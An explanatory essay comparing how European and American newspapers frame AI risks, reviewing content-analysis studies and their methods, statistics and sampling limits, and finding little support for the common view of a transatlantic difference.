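# How European and American Newspapers Frame the Risks of AI

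## What is the claimed difference, and how can it be tested?

Newspapers and news websites have covered artificial intelligence (AI) extensively since about the mid-2010s. Communication researchers study this coverage for much the same reason they once studied coverage of nuclear power and biotechnology. Few readers are experts on the subject, so they rely on the media to form a view of it, as Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025) point out in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*. News can influence which issues people and politicians consider important, which scholars call agenda setting. It can also influence how they understand an issue, depending on what a report selects and leaves out.

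Many people hold that European newspapers focus on corporate power, democracy and rights when they cover the risks of AI, while American newspapers focus on catastrophe or losing a race with China. Researchers usually test such claims with content analysis, in which people or software systematically sort texts into defined categories so that the texts can be counted and compared. Few content analyses compare European and American newspapers directly, though. Most of those that do rely on articles in English, and their data mostly end by October 2024.

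### Four statements

The common view bundles together four statements, and each could be true without the others.

1. European newspapers stress power and rights: they present AI risk as a matter of company power, democracy, discrimination, privacy or other legal rights.
2. American newspapers stress catastrophe: they present AI risk as loss of control, mass harm or human extinction.
3. American newspapers stress competition: they present AI as a race between states or companies, in which the risk is falling behind.
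4. These differences are connected with the different rules that governments on the two sides have made.

The word "stress" can mean that newspapers on one continent cover a theme more than newspapers on the other, or that they cover it more than other themes. If 8% of American articles about AI dwelt on catastrophe and 4% of European ones did, American newspapers would stress catastrophe twice as much as European newspapers but still give it little attention. The two comparisons can give opposite impressions of the same numbers, so a fair test has to report both.

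The two statements about American newspapers are also in tension. Readers who fear that AI will escape human control have a reason to want it slowed down, while those who fear that China will develop it first have a reason to want it sped up. Both themes could be common in the American press, perhaps in different outlets, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The claim about rules is the hardest to test because a difference in coverage and a difference in law, such as the EU AI Act (the European Union's general law on AI), could be connected in several ways. Coverage might have pushed legislators, a long legislative debate might have given journalists stories about rights, or older political habits might have shaped both. With only two sides to compare, a correlation proves almost nothing, so researchers would have to show what came first and through whom the influence passed.

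### What a frame is

The standard definition of framing comes from Entman's *Framing* (1993). To frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them ...", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Frames define a problem, diagnose its causes, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though a particular text need not do all four. Entman's example is the Cold War frame, under which American foreign news highlighted civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support for the other side.

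To show how strong the effect can be, Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain. The other offered a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most subjects (72%) preferred the certain programme. When the experimenters described the same programmes in terms of deaths (400 people die for certain, or a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do), only 22% preferred the certain one.

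The experiment used what later scholars call equivalence frames, which state identical facts in different words. News reports mostly frame events by emphasis, choosing which facts and voices to put forward, so the size of the effect in the laboratory is a poor guide to the size of a newspaper's effect. In an invented example of emphasis, three reporters have exactly the same facts about a bank that uses an AI system to decide on loans. For six months, a fault in the system marks down applicants from certain postcodes, and the bank wrongly refuses 4,000 people before it notices, switches the system off and apologises.

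| | Power and rights frame | Catastrophe frame | Competition frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | Bank's secret algorithm shut 4,000 people out of credit | For six months, nobody at the bank understood its AI | Loan blunder sets our banks back in the AI race |
| Problem | Customers lost fair treatment and had no means of appeal | People handed decisions to a machine that they could not supervise | Domestic banks may give up on AI while foreign rivals press on |
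| Cause | A company that answers to nobody for its software | Systems that advance faster than human control over them | Too little investment, and nervous regulators |
| Judgement | Unjust | Reckless | Bad for the country |
| Remedy | A right to an explanation, compensation, fines | Limits on what AI may decide, and a pause on stronger systems | Better home-grown systems, and rules that do not slow them down |

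None of the three reports contains a false statement. The catastrophe version is the biggest stretch, because its writer has to treat a fault in a bank as a sign of something much larger, probably by quoting an expert near the end. A study's results depend on decisions such as whether coders should count one such quotation as a catastrophe frame.

Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, adopts this definition but notes the objection of three other scholars that definitions of this sort are "too loose to have practical value". To address this, she borrows four criteria from earlier work. A frame must have recognisable conceptual and linguistic features, journalists must commonly use it, readers must be able to tell it from other frames, and people other than the researcher must be able to recognise it. The competition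 frame meets these criteria fairly easily. The power and rights frame meets them less clearly, because it covers complaints about monopoly, privacy and racial bias that a reader might not see as one thing.

### Frame, topic, risk category and tone

Many studies that readers cite as evidence about frames have instead measured related features, such as topic, risk category or tone. In the bank example, all three reports are about consumer finance and have a negative tone. Their risk category, meaning the kind of harm, would probably be discrimination, or perhaps system failure. A researcher who recorded only these features would record the three reports as identical.

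Graves-Sandriman complains that some researchers promise frames but produce a list of topics, and she cites Nguyen and Hekman's *The news framing of artificial intelligence* (2022) as an example. Nguyen and Hekman collected 3,098 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*, used software to cluster them by the words they contained, and inferred a frame from the most prevalent words in each cluster. They counted mentions of four risks separately, using a dictionary of words associated with each risk, and scored tone with a third tool. In their defence, they define framing as emphasis on some elements of a story above others, and a cluster of words does capture emphasis. But it does not capture cause, judgement or remedy, which is where the three reports on the bank differ.

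Another problem is that risk categories do not match the frames. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, sorted articles from six countries into the seven broad categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which merges 56 earlier lists of AI risks. One category, socioeconomic and environmental harms, includes both the concentration of power and competitive dynamics, so it groups articles in the power and rights frame with articles about an AI race. The narrower entry for competitive dynamics does not match the competition frame either, because it describes a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems, while the competition frame treats losing the race as the danger. The category for failures of AI systems includes both a machine that pursues its own goals against humanity's and an unreliable chatbot. Rights complaints are split among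 the categories for discrimination, privacy and misuse, the last of which includes surveillance.

A difference in tone can also look like a difference in framing. Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, had language models state the moral of 8,924 articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but adjusting for their more negative tone shrank the gap to 5.0 points. The sample includes no European outlets, so it can't show how European and American coverage differ. It does suggest that newspapers that are more negative in general can appear to be especially worried about AI.

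### Three ways of coding an article

Hand coding begins with a codebook, a document that defines each category and gives rules for doubtful cases. Zai and colleagues used one to study eight Swiss, German, British and American newspapers. They searched a press database for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents and found 2,594 articles published from November 2020 to November 2022. Eleven coders trained on the codebook, coded a trial batch, met again to clear up confusion, and coded two more batches, the second of which was used to measure their agreement. They marked every frame they found, who voiced it and, where applicable, whether the position was for or against AI. Removing articles with no storyline about AI left 1,588.

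Agreement between coders needs a correction for luck, because two people who tick boxes at random will still agree some of the time. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form of a widely used measure:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose two coders read ten articles and note whether each contains the catastrophe frame. Both find it in two articles, neither finds it in seven, and they disagree about one, so observed disagreement is 1/10, or 0.10. Expected disagreement is the chance that two answers drawn at random from all 20 would differ. Five of the 20 answers are "present" and 15 are "absent", so that chance is 2 × (5/20) × (15/19), or about 0.39. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.10/0.39, or roughly 0.75.

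Now suppose that the frame is rarer. The coders agree that it is absent from nine articles and disagree about the tenth. They still agree on 90% of the articles, but the pool now holds 1 "present" and 19 "absent". Expected disagreement is 0.10, the same as observed disagreement, so alpha falls to zero and the coding gives no evidence that the coders can recognise the frame. Since catastrophe may well be rare in news about AI, a high percentage of agreement on it means little without a figure corrected for chance. Zai and colleagues used a related coefficient with its own correction for chance and reached 0.70 for frames, which they judged satisfactory.

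Topic models replace the reader with software that groups words that occur together. The researcher reduces the articles to lists of words and chooses how many groups the program should find. The program returns each group as a list of words, called a "topic", and estimates how much of each topic every article contains, but it doesn't name the topics. For their second analysis of the same newspapers, Zai and colleagues chose 100 topics, and two of the researchers assigned each topic to a frame based on its 15 most typical words. For example, they assigned a list with "firm", "investor", "boom", "venture" and "nvidia" to economic optimism.

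Hand coding and topic modelling both found that AI as progress was the most common frame, at 35.5% and an estimated 29.6% of all frames respectively. But the hand coders mostly found the favourable version of that frame, while the topic model mostly found the critical version. Zai and colleagues attribute this difference to the software scoring word combinations without their context. A separate program that picked out names attributed 32.8% of voices to politicians, compared with 3.2% by hand, because it could not distinguish politicians who speak in an article from those who are only mentioned. Topic models are therefore reasonably good at identifying what the press writes about, but poor at identifying which side it takes.

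Classification by a large language model falls somewhere between the two. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GPT-4o to analyse 42,853 articles from 27 countries in three steps. The model first decided whether each article described any effect of an AI system, good or bad. For the 32,439 that did, it summarised every negative effect in one sentence, producing 47,731 summaries from 16,312 articles. It then put each summary into one category of risk. The researchers checked this last step against 1,060 summaries that two of them had labelled by hand. The two labellers agreed very closely, with an alpha of 0.97, but they were refining the definitions as they went, so this figure can't be used to predict how well outsiders would agree using the same codebook.

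Precision, recall and F1 measure how accurately such software classifies articles. Suppose 20 of 100 articles contain the catastrophe frame, and a program flags 25 articles, 15 of them correctly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 15/25 or 0.60. Recall is the share of articles with the frame that the program flags, 15/20 or 0.75. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67 here. The program's flags would give a prevalence (the share of articles in a sample that contain a category) of 25%, but the true prevalence is 20%.

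In the 27-country study, the yes-or-no filter had a precision of 0.81, a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.82. Sorting into categories was less accurate, with an average F1 of 0.60, although Allaham and colleagues judged only 14.6% of the labels plainly wrong and most of the other mismatches defensible. They kept six categories with a recall of at least 0.70. The category for structure and power, the closest one to corporate power, had a recall of 0.27 (about 6 of 22 cases), so they dropped it, and they never had a category for competition. Both gaps matter for the transatlantic claim.

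The existential category survived, but its definition in the paper's printed instructions is about unequal access to AI and repeats the definition of the ethical category above it almost word for word. GPT-4o still found 95% of the summaries that humans had labelled existential, apparently by relying on the category's name. Its precision was 0.75, and it applied the label to about 48 summaries, compared with 38 for the humans. This excess would not distort a comparison between continents if it were the same on both, but the published scores pool all the countries, so they don't show whether it was. The six-country study scored better, with an average F1 of 0.90, but its seven broad categories do not match the frames, as the race example shows.

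Errors also depend on the model used. Piper and Pearman ran every article through both GPT-4o and Gemini, with eight variants of the instructions. Human raters found most keywords from both models relevant, but the models' rankings of the most common keywords overlapped only weakly to moderately.

### The share of what?

Prevalence means nothing until the reader knows which articles make up the whole. Imagine two countries whose newspapers each publish 1,000 articles about AI.

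| | All AI articles | Articles that mention a harm | Articles with the catastrophe frame | Share of all AI articles | Share of harm articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1,000 | 400 | 100 | 10% | 25% |
| Country B | 1,000 | 200 | 70 | 7% | 35% |

Readers in country A see the catastrophe frame more often, but journalists in country B use it more often when they write about harm. A headline could therefore correctly rank either country first, depending on the measure.

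The choice of denominator matters because the share of AI articles that mention harm differs so much between studies. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), an earlier paper by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, found that 17,590 of 91,930 AI articles (19.1%) mentioned a negative effect. In the 27-country study, the share was 38% (16,312 of 42,853). Both 2025 studies report their risk categories as shares of harm articles only. Those shares add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several harms. In the six-country study, for example, the US shares total about 152%. Zai and colleagues report shares of frames, so their percentages cannot be compared directly with those of Allaham and colleagues.

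Restricting the count to harm articles probably undercounts the competition frame in particular. The instructions to GPT-4o specified harms that result from an AI system or its use. Falling behind China would be a harm from not having the system, so an article about that risk alone may never be counted. A low figure for competition in such data would be weak evidence that newspapers ignore it.

Even the set of "all AI articles" depends on how a study defines it. Piper and Pearman searched for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found 48,201 articles, some of them about Air India. They kept the 8,924 in which a language model listed AI among the three central topics, a test with an F1 of 0.85 against human judgement. A study that kept every passing mention would have a denominator about five times as large, and its shares would be correspondingly smaller.

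### Which articles get into the sample

Paywalls skew the sample before any coding begins. Allaham and colleagues collected links to articles and tried to download the text. They succeeded with 31,252 of 178,172 links (17.5%) in the six-country study and with 26.2% in the 27-country study. The other articles had vanished or were behind a paywall or a sign-up page. The largest remaining American sources in the six-country study are *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider*, each with more articles than *The Washington Post* or *The New York Times*. *The Wall Street Journal* is not among the 18 largest. Business titles may well give more attention to markets and less to civil rights than general newspapers do. Zai and colleagues, like Piper and Pearman, avoided the problem by using a licensed press archive, but covered far fewer outlets.

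English-only searches miss most newspaper coverage in continental Europe. The 2024 paper included 37,056 articles from the United States, 8,543 from the United Kingdom and 770 from Germany, the only European Union member among the ten countries with the most articles. English-language articles from Germany presumably come mostly from outlets that write for readers abroad, so they are a doubtful sample of what Germans read. The European part of the 27-country sample is also mostly British and Irish. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues acknowledge that the United Kingdom cannot represent Europe because it has left the European Union, which approaches AI risk differently. Zai and colleagues read newspapers in German, but they pooled the four countries in their results, and their articles end two weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

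Some studies also rely heavily on one newspaper or one company to represent a country. *The Guardian*, which has no paywall and leans left, supplied 803 of the 2,114 British articles (38%) in the six-country study, and it is the only British outlet among the four that Nguyen and Hekman studied. Zai and colleagues took one quality paper and one tabloid from each country, but their two American papers, *The Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Post*, both belong to News Corp.

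Significance tests do not solve this problem. Allaham and colleagues used a chi-square test to check whether the differences between countries are larger than chance would produce, and that test treats every article as an independent observation. But the 803 articles from *The Guardian* share editors, a house style and a fairly small group of technology reporters. If British and American coverage differ in that sample, the cause may be a difference between the countries or one newspaper's unusually strong interest in certain harms, and the totals by country cannot show which.

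## Which AI risks do outlets on each side report most often?

European and American outlets report much the same AI risks, in nearly the same order of frequency. Harm to society and the economy ranks at or near the top, and human extinction ranks near the bottom. The main evidence comes from two studies that Allaham and colleagues published in 2025, one covering 27 countries and the other six. The clear differences they found are mostly not the ones the common view predicts.

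The second study is not an independent check on the first. Both used GPT-4o to read articles from January 2022 to October 2024, and their samples probably overlap heavily because both include American and British outlets.

### Europe and North America

The researchers began the 27-country study with 1.2 million article links and narrowed these to about 164,000 before downloading the text. The results cover only the 16,312 articles in which GPT-4o found a harm, about one link in 70. The percentages below are shares of each region's harm articles.

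| Category of harm | Europe | North America | European lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | 52.2% | 50.9% | 1.3 |
| Legal and rights | 34.3% | 32.9% | 1.4 |
| Cognitive | 16.0% | 14.1% | 1.9 |
| Content safety | 11.5% | 7.6% | 3.9 |
| Existential | 9.0% | 6.7% | 2.3 |

The categories of harm rank in the same order in both regions. Legal and rights harms are the category closest to what European outlets are commonly thought to emphasize, and GPT-4o found them in 34.3% of European articles that mention harm and 32.9% of North American ones. This gap could be due to sampling error. If European outlets mentioned harm at the average rate for the whole sample, their share is based on about 2,700 articles and has a margin of error of about 1.8 points either way. The gap could also come from GPT-4o detecting these harms more reliably in European articles. If 47% of harm articles in both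 regions mentioned them, and GPT-4o caught 73% of the European cases and 70% of the North American ones, it would have reported the same two shares, leaving aside false positives.

Europe's share for existential harms, the category closest to the catastrophe frame, is about a third higher than North America's, the reverse of the common view. One possible reason is that the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, though the researchers did not test this. The widest gap is in content safety, a label that usually covers hateful, sexual or violent output. The common view includes no prediction about this category.

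Europe leads in every row, which suggests a cause other than a special interest in rights or extinction. The five European shares add up to 123% and the North American ones to 112%, so European articles fell into more of these categories on average. That could happen if European articles were longer or more often surveyed the dangers of AI in general. Dividing each share by its region's total gives a rough measure of relative emphasis. Legal and rights harms then make up 27.9% of the European total and 29.3% of the North American one, so North America leads. Existential harms make up 7.3% and 6.0%, so Europe still leads there, but by less.

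### A mostly British Europe

"Europe" in this study means mainly the United Kingdom and Ireland, which supplied 87% of the 7,081 European articles the researchers downloaded. Germany, France, Bulgaria, Italy and Iceland together supplied about 8%, or fewer than 600 articles over almost three years.

Even a large difference between continental and American coverage would barely show in such a sample. If outlets in those five countries mentioned rights ten points more often than British and Irish outlets did, the European average would rise by about 0.8 points. Raising it by five points would take a lead of more than 60 points. The near-tie on rights is therefore evidence about British and Irish outlets, but it is almost no evidence about newspapers in continental Europe.

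The study also has no figure for corporate power, because the researchers dropped the "structure and power" category for its low recall. That category covered the concentration of power and AI resources in a few companies or governments, probably the part of the claim that people repeat most.

A researcher who knows how many cases the software misses can adjust for low recall. But GPT-4o's recall of 27% rests on only 22 cases, so the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 11% to 50%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a paper about language models that check the work of automated agents, shows how much this uncertainty matters. If such a checker catches about a fifth of the defects and reports a defect rate of 10%, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos were probably right to drop the category.

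Of the 1,060 harms that the researchers labelled by hand, only 22 were about structure and power, and 38 were existential. If those harms are typical, outlets around the world rarely report the concentration of power as a harm in its own right. However, each harm received only one label, so a story about a large company that misuses personal data may have been labelled as privacy.

### Correcting the existential figures

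The existential-risk result contradicts the common view most directly, so it needs the closest check. GPT-4o applied the existential-risk label somewhat too often, possibly in part because the label's printed definition mistakenly describes unequal access to AI.

The instructions printed with the six-country study contain the same mistake, though the instructions GPT-4o received may not have. If GPT-4o did receive the mistaken definition, it may have classified some stories about unequal access to AI as being about existential threats, and outlets that write a lot about unequal access would then appear to write a lot about extinction.

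A standard correction for such errors, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, goes back to work on medical screening tests in the 1970s. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language models. Let *p* be the share that the software reports and *t* the true share. Let *r* be the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, meaning the share of items outside the category that the software flags anyway. The reported share consists of true cases that the software found plus false alarms:

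p = r × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for the true share gives:

t = (p − f) / (r − f)

Among the hand-labelled harms, 12 of GPT-4o's 48 existential labels were false alarms, and 1,022 harms were not existential, so the false-alarm rate *f* is about 1.2%. With a recall of 95%, the European share becomes (9.0 − 1.2) / (95 − 1.2), or 8.3%, and the North American share becomes 5.9%. The gap remains, and it would remain at any error rates that are the same on both sides, because subtracting one corrected share from the other cancels the *f* in the numerators. Shared errors can make a real gap look smaller but cannot create one.

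Unequal error rates can create an apparent gap between the regions. If the false-positive rate were 1.2% in North America but about 3.6% in Europe, the true share would be 5.9% in both. That threefold difference may sound unlikely, but the calculation is only a rough check because it applies a rate per harm to shares of articles. *Catching One in Five* warns against mixing units in this way.

The mismatch probably makes the gap between Europe and North America look more robust than it is. An article counts as existential if GPT-4o flags any of its harms as existential, and the average harm article contains 2.9 harms. If each harm has an independent 1.2% chance of being wrongly flagged, about 3.4% of articles with no existential harm will still get the label. With that false-positive rate, the true shares would be about 6.1% for Europe and 3.6% for North America.

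On this version, a European false-positive rate of about 2% per harm would be enough to erase the gap. European articles made up about a sixth of those the researchers downloaded. If they also accounted for a sixth of the hand-labelled harms, an even spread of errors would put two of the 12 false positives in Europe, and three or four would close the gap. The researchers could settle this by reporting how many of the 12 came from European articles.

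Rare categories are particularly vulnerable to this problem. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an extreme example in which only 0.1% of content breaks a platform's rules, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% is enough to make about half of all detections wrong. Existential harms are much more common, at 7% or 9% of harm articles, but false positives at a rate that would barely affect the societal category, which makes up about half of harm articles, can still account for a large part of the existential category.

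The correction also depends on the accuracy of the human labels. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, used the same formula, which lowered the estimated share of promotional posts from 23.9% to 15.0%. The corrected share of educational posts was 12.7% using one annotator's labels and 24.0% using the other's. The two annotators in the 27-country study agreed with each other far more closely.

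European outlets may therefore mention extinction somewhat more often than North American ones, or about equally often. North American outlets would be ahead only if the errors were even more lopsided, and there is no evidence of that in the published scores.

### The United States and the United Kingdom

The six-country study, which appeared in July 2025, reports results separately for the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, so it avoids the problem of defining "Europe". Allaham and colleagues searched a database of online news for 40 terms, 31 of them taken from articles in *The New York Times*, and found 921,057 links on 244 websites. They then kept only links from a curated list of news sites, which excludes aggregators and distributors of press releases. This left 178,172 links, from which they downloaded 31,252 articles. Using GPT-4o, they identified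 an effect of AI in 20,935 articles and extracted 36,793 harms from 12,385 of those articles. American outlets published 7,983 of the articles that mentioned harms, and British outlets published 2,114.

The researchers checked each step by hand. They read 300 articles and judged that 77% described an effect of AI. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.82 on the same articles, but it flagged only 67% of the full set, so it may have missed a fair number. Its summaries captured the harms accurately in 48 of 50 articles. The researchers also sorted 300 harms into the seven categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. GPT-4o's F1 on this step ranged from 0.76 for human-computer interaction, which covers over-reliance on AI and loss of autonomy, to 1.00 for failures of AI systems. That last score is probably based on a few dozen cases at most.

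It is unclear which categories GPT-4o used. Allaham and colleagues write that they gave it the repository's subcategories, but the instructions in the extended version of their paper list the 32 categories of the 27-country study. They may have printed the wrong instructions, or matched the 32 categories to the seven afterwards without describing that step.

The table gives the results for the United States and the United Kingdom as shares of each country's harm articles. It also gives two sets of chi-square statistics, which measure how far the counts differ from those expected by chance. The first set comes from the paper and compares all six countries. The second is calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix and compares only the United States and the United Kingdom.

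| Category | United States | United Kingdom | Chi-square, six countries | Chi-square, US and UK only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 37.4% | 36.8% | 54.8 | 0.2 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31.1% | 38.0% | 46.9 | 36.4 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 20.2% | 21.2% | 26.0 | 1.0 |
| Failures of AI systems | 20.1% | 18.9% | 28.9 | 1.4 |
| Misinformation | 19.5% | 18.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
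| Privacy and security | 14.4% | 15.4% | Not significant | 1.3 |
| Human-computer interaction | 9.2% | 10.9% | 11.2 | 5.8 |

(The paper's main text gives the first American figure as 37.3%, but the counts round to 37.4%.)

The misuse row shows how the test works. Across the two countries, 3,288 of 10,097 harm articles (32.6%) mention misuse. If the rate were the same in both countries, about 688 of the 2,114 British articles would mention it, but 804 do. Squaring the difference of 116 and dividing by 688 gives about 19.4. Doing the same for the British articles that do not mention misuse and for the two American groups, then adding the four results, gives 36.4. When two countries have the same rate, chance produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. With six countries, there are more chance differences to add up, so the threshold is 11.07.

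The six-country results pass their threshold in six of the seven categories. This shows that the countries do not all share one rate in those categories, but not that American and British outlets differ. *Fisher's exact approach for post hoc analysis of a chi-squared test* (Shan and Gerstenberger, 2017) illustrates the problem with a survey of 274 boaters at Lake Mead in Nevada. Awareness of zebra mussels, an invasive species, varied strongly with the type of boating. In follow-up tests, pleasure boaters and jet skiers departed from the overall pattern, but anglers did not.

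The same thing happens with AI risks. The highest statistic in the six-country column, 54.8, is for socioeconomic and environmental harms, where the American and British shares are nearly identical. More than three quarters of that total comes from India and Israel, whose outlets report such harms much less often (28.9% and 25.2%). For failures of AI systems, most of the statistic comes from India and Australia. The six countries do differ, but these results provide almost no information about how American and European newspapers differ.

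Between the United States and the United Kingdom alone, only the gap on misuse is clearly larger than chance would produce. The gap on human-computer interaction passes the 3.84 threshold, but running seven tests makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. Under the adjustment for multiple tests that Shan and Gerstenberger use, the second-strongest result would need a p-value below about 1.4%, and human-computer interaction has 1.6%. GPT-4o also handled this category least accurately.

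British and American outlets hardly differ in the categories closest to the common view. Discrimination and privacy, which cover most rights complaints, are each about one point higher in Britain, and failures of AI systems, which include machines pursuing their own goals, are about one point higher in America. These gaps are in the direction the common view predicts, but chance could easily explain all three. The 27-country study's results on extinction lean the opposite way.

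### What the British lead on misuse means

*The Guardian*'s reporting could account for part of the 6.9-point gap in misuse coverage between British and American outlets, but probably not all of it. The newspaper supplied 38% of the British harm articles. If every other British outlet had reported misuse at the American rate, about half of *The Guardian*'s harm articles would have had to mention it to produce the British total.

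The statistic of 36.4 still overstates the evidence for a gap, because articles from the same outlet tend to resemble each other. Given how many articles each outlet supplied, a correlation of little more than 0.02 between articles from the same outlet would be enough for the gap to be due to chance. The gap may also partly reflect the mix of outlets, since *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* supplied almost a quarter of the American articles, and business titles may write less about scams and fake images. American outlets of different political leanings also differ more on misuse than the two countries do.

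Even if the gap is real, it doesn't clearly support any of the three frames, because the misuse category has three different parts. One covers disinformation, surveillance and political influence, another covers cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and the third covers fraud, scams and personal manipulation, including plagiarism and humiliating sexual images. If British outlets lead on surveillance, that supports the idea that they stress rights. If they lead on weapons, they are closer to the catastrophe frame. If they lead on scams and fake images, which would fit Europe's lead on content safety in the 27-country study, the gap has little to do with the common view.

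Equal totals can hide differences in the same way. The category of socioeconomic and environmental harms includes the concentration of power, lost jobs, weak regulation and environmental damage. If British outlets wrote twice as much as American ones about powerful companies, and American outlets wrote twice as much as British ones about jobs, the two totals could still match.

The data needed to find out may already exist. Allaham and colleagues write that GPT-4o assigned each harm to a subcategory and that they combined these into seven groups for publication. If the subcategory data exist, separate American and British counts for the concentration of power and for machines that pursue their own goals would test two parts of the common view far more directly than any of their published figures.

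## Is American coverage more negative or more anxious?

European and American newspapers largely report the same risks, but they can still leave readers in different moods. Researchers have tried to measure that mood, with conflicting results. In one comparison, American coverage was more optimistic than European coverage. In another, two British newspapers scored higher for anxiety than either American one. The most detailed study of negativity in American coverage includes no European newspapers.

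The researchers also measured different things. Tone is whether an article is positive, neutral or negative. Anxiety, as used below, is the impression that AI is an autonomous force that nobody controls, which even a cheerful article can give. Severity is how grave the reported risks are, and even a calm article can report grave risks. A high score on any of these doesn't necessarily mean that a newspaper is especially worried about AI, because some newspapers are negative about most things.

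### Thirty days of the pandemic

Duberry and Hamidi (2021), in *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared *The New York Times* with four European outlets: *Le Temps* (Switzerland), *Le Monde* (France), *The Guardian* (United Kingdom) and *Politico Europe*. They collected all 54 articles that mentioned AI over 30 days and hand-coded the 35 that also mentioned COVID-19. The American articles were more optimistic than pessimistic, while the European ones weighed risks and benefits more evenly.

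Thirty-five articles is an average of seven per outlet. Even if ten of them came from *The New York Times* and seven of those were optimistic, the share of optimistic articles in its wider coverage could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

The timing is a bigger problem, because Europe was at the peak of the crisis during those 30 days and the United States was not yet badly affected. Duberry and Hamidi argue that the framing of AI followed the course of the pandemic. If so, the contrast mostly reflects how far the virus had spread in each place, and an American newspaper might have sounded more European a few weeks later. They call for a larger sample to check this.

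### How the anxiety index works

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) set out to measure "AI anxiety" rather than tone. They use the term for the feeling that stories convey when they present AI as an alien thing people have come across, not as a system people build and answer for. They argue that both hopeful and fearful stories can distort AI in this way.

They used 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, eight European and two American, published from June 2022 to May 2023. ChatGPT launched midway through this period. They built the index in four steps.

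1. Software recorded a series of features for each headline. Some concern the way the headline presents AI, such as whether AI is the one acting and whether its verb describes a human action. Others are signs of clickbait, such as questions, pronouns and very easy wording. Headlines that named few people, places or organisations counted as more anxious. GPT-4o also checked whether the headline showed AI as dehumanising, escaping control, replacing people or being dangerous in some other way.
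2. Sanguinetti and Palomo dropped five features to make the rest more consistent with each other, which left nine.
3. They put the nine on a common scale and ran a principal component analysis, which condenses many measurements into a few combined scores. It gave them three.
4. They added the three scores together and rescaled the total to run from 0 to 10.

The weak point is consistency. McDonald's omega estimates how much of the variation in a combined score comes from one thing that all its ingredients share. It runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The index reached 0.587, and only after the five features had gone. With standardised features, the formula is:

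omega = (sum of loadings)² / [(sum of loadings)² + sum of unshared variances]

A feature's loading is its correlation with the factor that all the features share, and its unshared variance is 1 minus the square of its loading. If all nine features had the same loading, an omega of 0.587 would imply a loading of about 0.37 and a correlation of only about 0.14 between any two features. Features that weakly related may not be measuring one thing.

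Adding the three scores makes this worse. Principal components are normally uncorrelated, so two headlines can reach the same total for unrelated reasons. *Ouest France* and *Münchner Merkur* often made AI the actor in their headlines, which is close to the core of the idea, but *Manchester Evening News*, which scored as the most anxious of the ten papers, seldom did.

Only one of the nine features records whether the headline mentions a danger. An invented headline such as "Will ChatGPT change how you cook dinner?" is a question, addresses the reader, concerns the future, makes AI the actor and names no person or place. It could easily score higher than "Leeds bank fined £4m over biased AI loan decisions". The index may therefore measure excitable headline writing fairly well, but it is a poor guide to a newspaper's level of concern about AI.

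In comments published with Sanguinetti and Palomo's paper, a reviewer asked why it was enough to study headlines alone and why they chose these countries. Sanguinetti and Palomo replied that headlines are useful for finding faults in how newspapers present AI because they are partial and sometimes misleading. They said they had chosen the top countries in a ranking of news sites and taken one national and one regional newspaper from each.

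### Two American newspapers among ten

Sanguinetti and Palomo's results put the ten papers in roughly this order:

| Newspaper | Country | Place (1 = most anxious) | Change in the index after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Manchester Evening News* | United Kingdom | 1 | +16.2% |
| *The Guardian* | United Kingdom | 2 | −6.2% |
| *The New York Times* | United States | 3 | Fell |
| *Ouest France* | France | 4 | Rose |
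| *Münchner Merkur* | Germany | 5 | +19.5% |
| *El País* | Spain | 6 or 7 | +12.9% |
| *San Francisco Chronicle* | United States | 6 or 7 | +49.5% |
| *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* | Germany | 8 or 9 | −19.7% |
| *Le Monde* | France | 8 or 9 | −9.1% |
| *La Voz de Galicia* | Spain | 10 | +59.4% |

The British papers rank first and second and the American ones third and sixth or seventh, so the table doesn't support the idea that American newspapers are more anxious than European ones in general. The clearer divide is between three English-language papers at the top and three continental ones at the bottom. Sanguinetti and Palomo take this as a sign of more sensational coverage in Britain and America. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* also groups Britain with the United States in public opinion.

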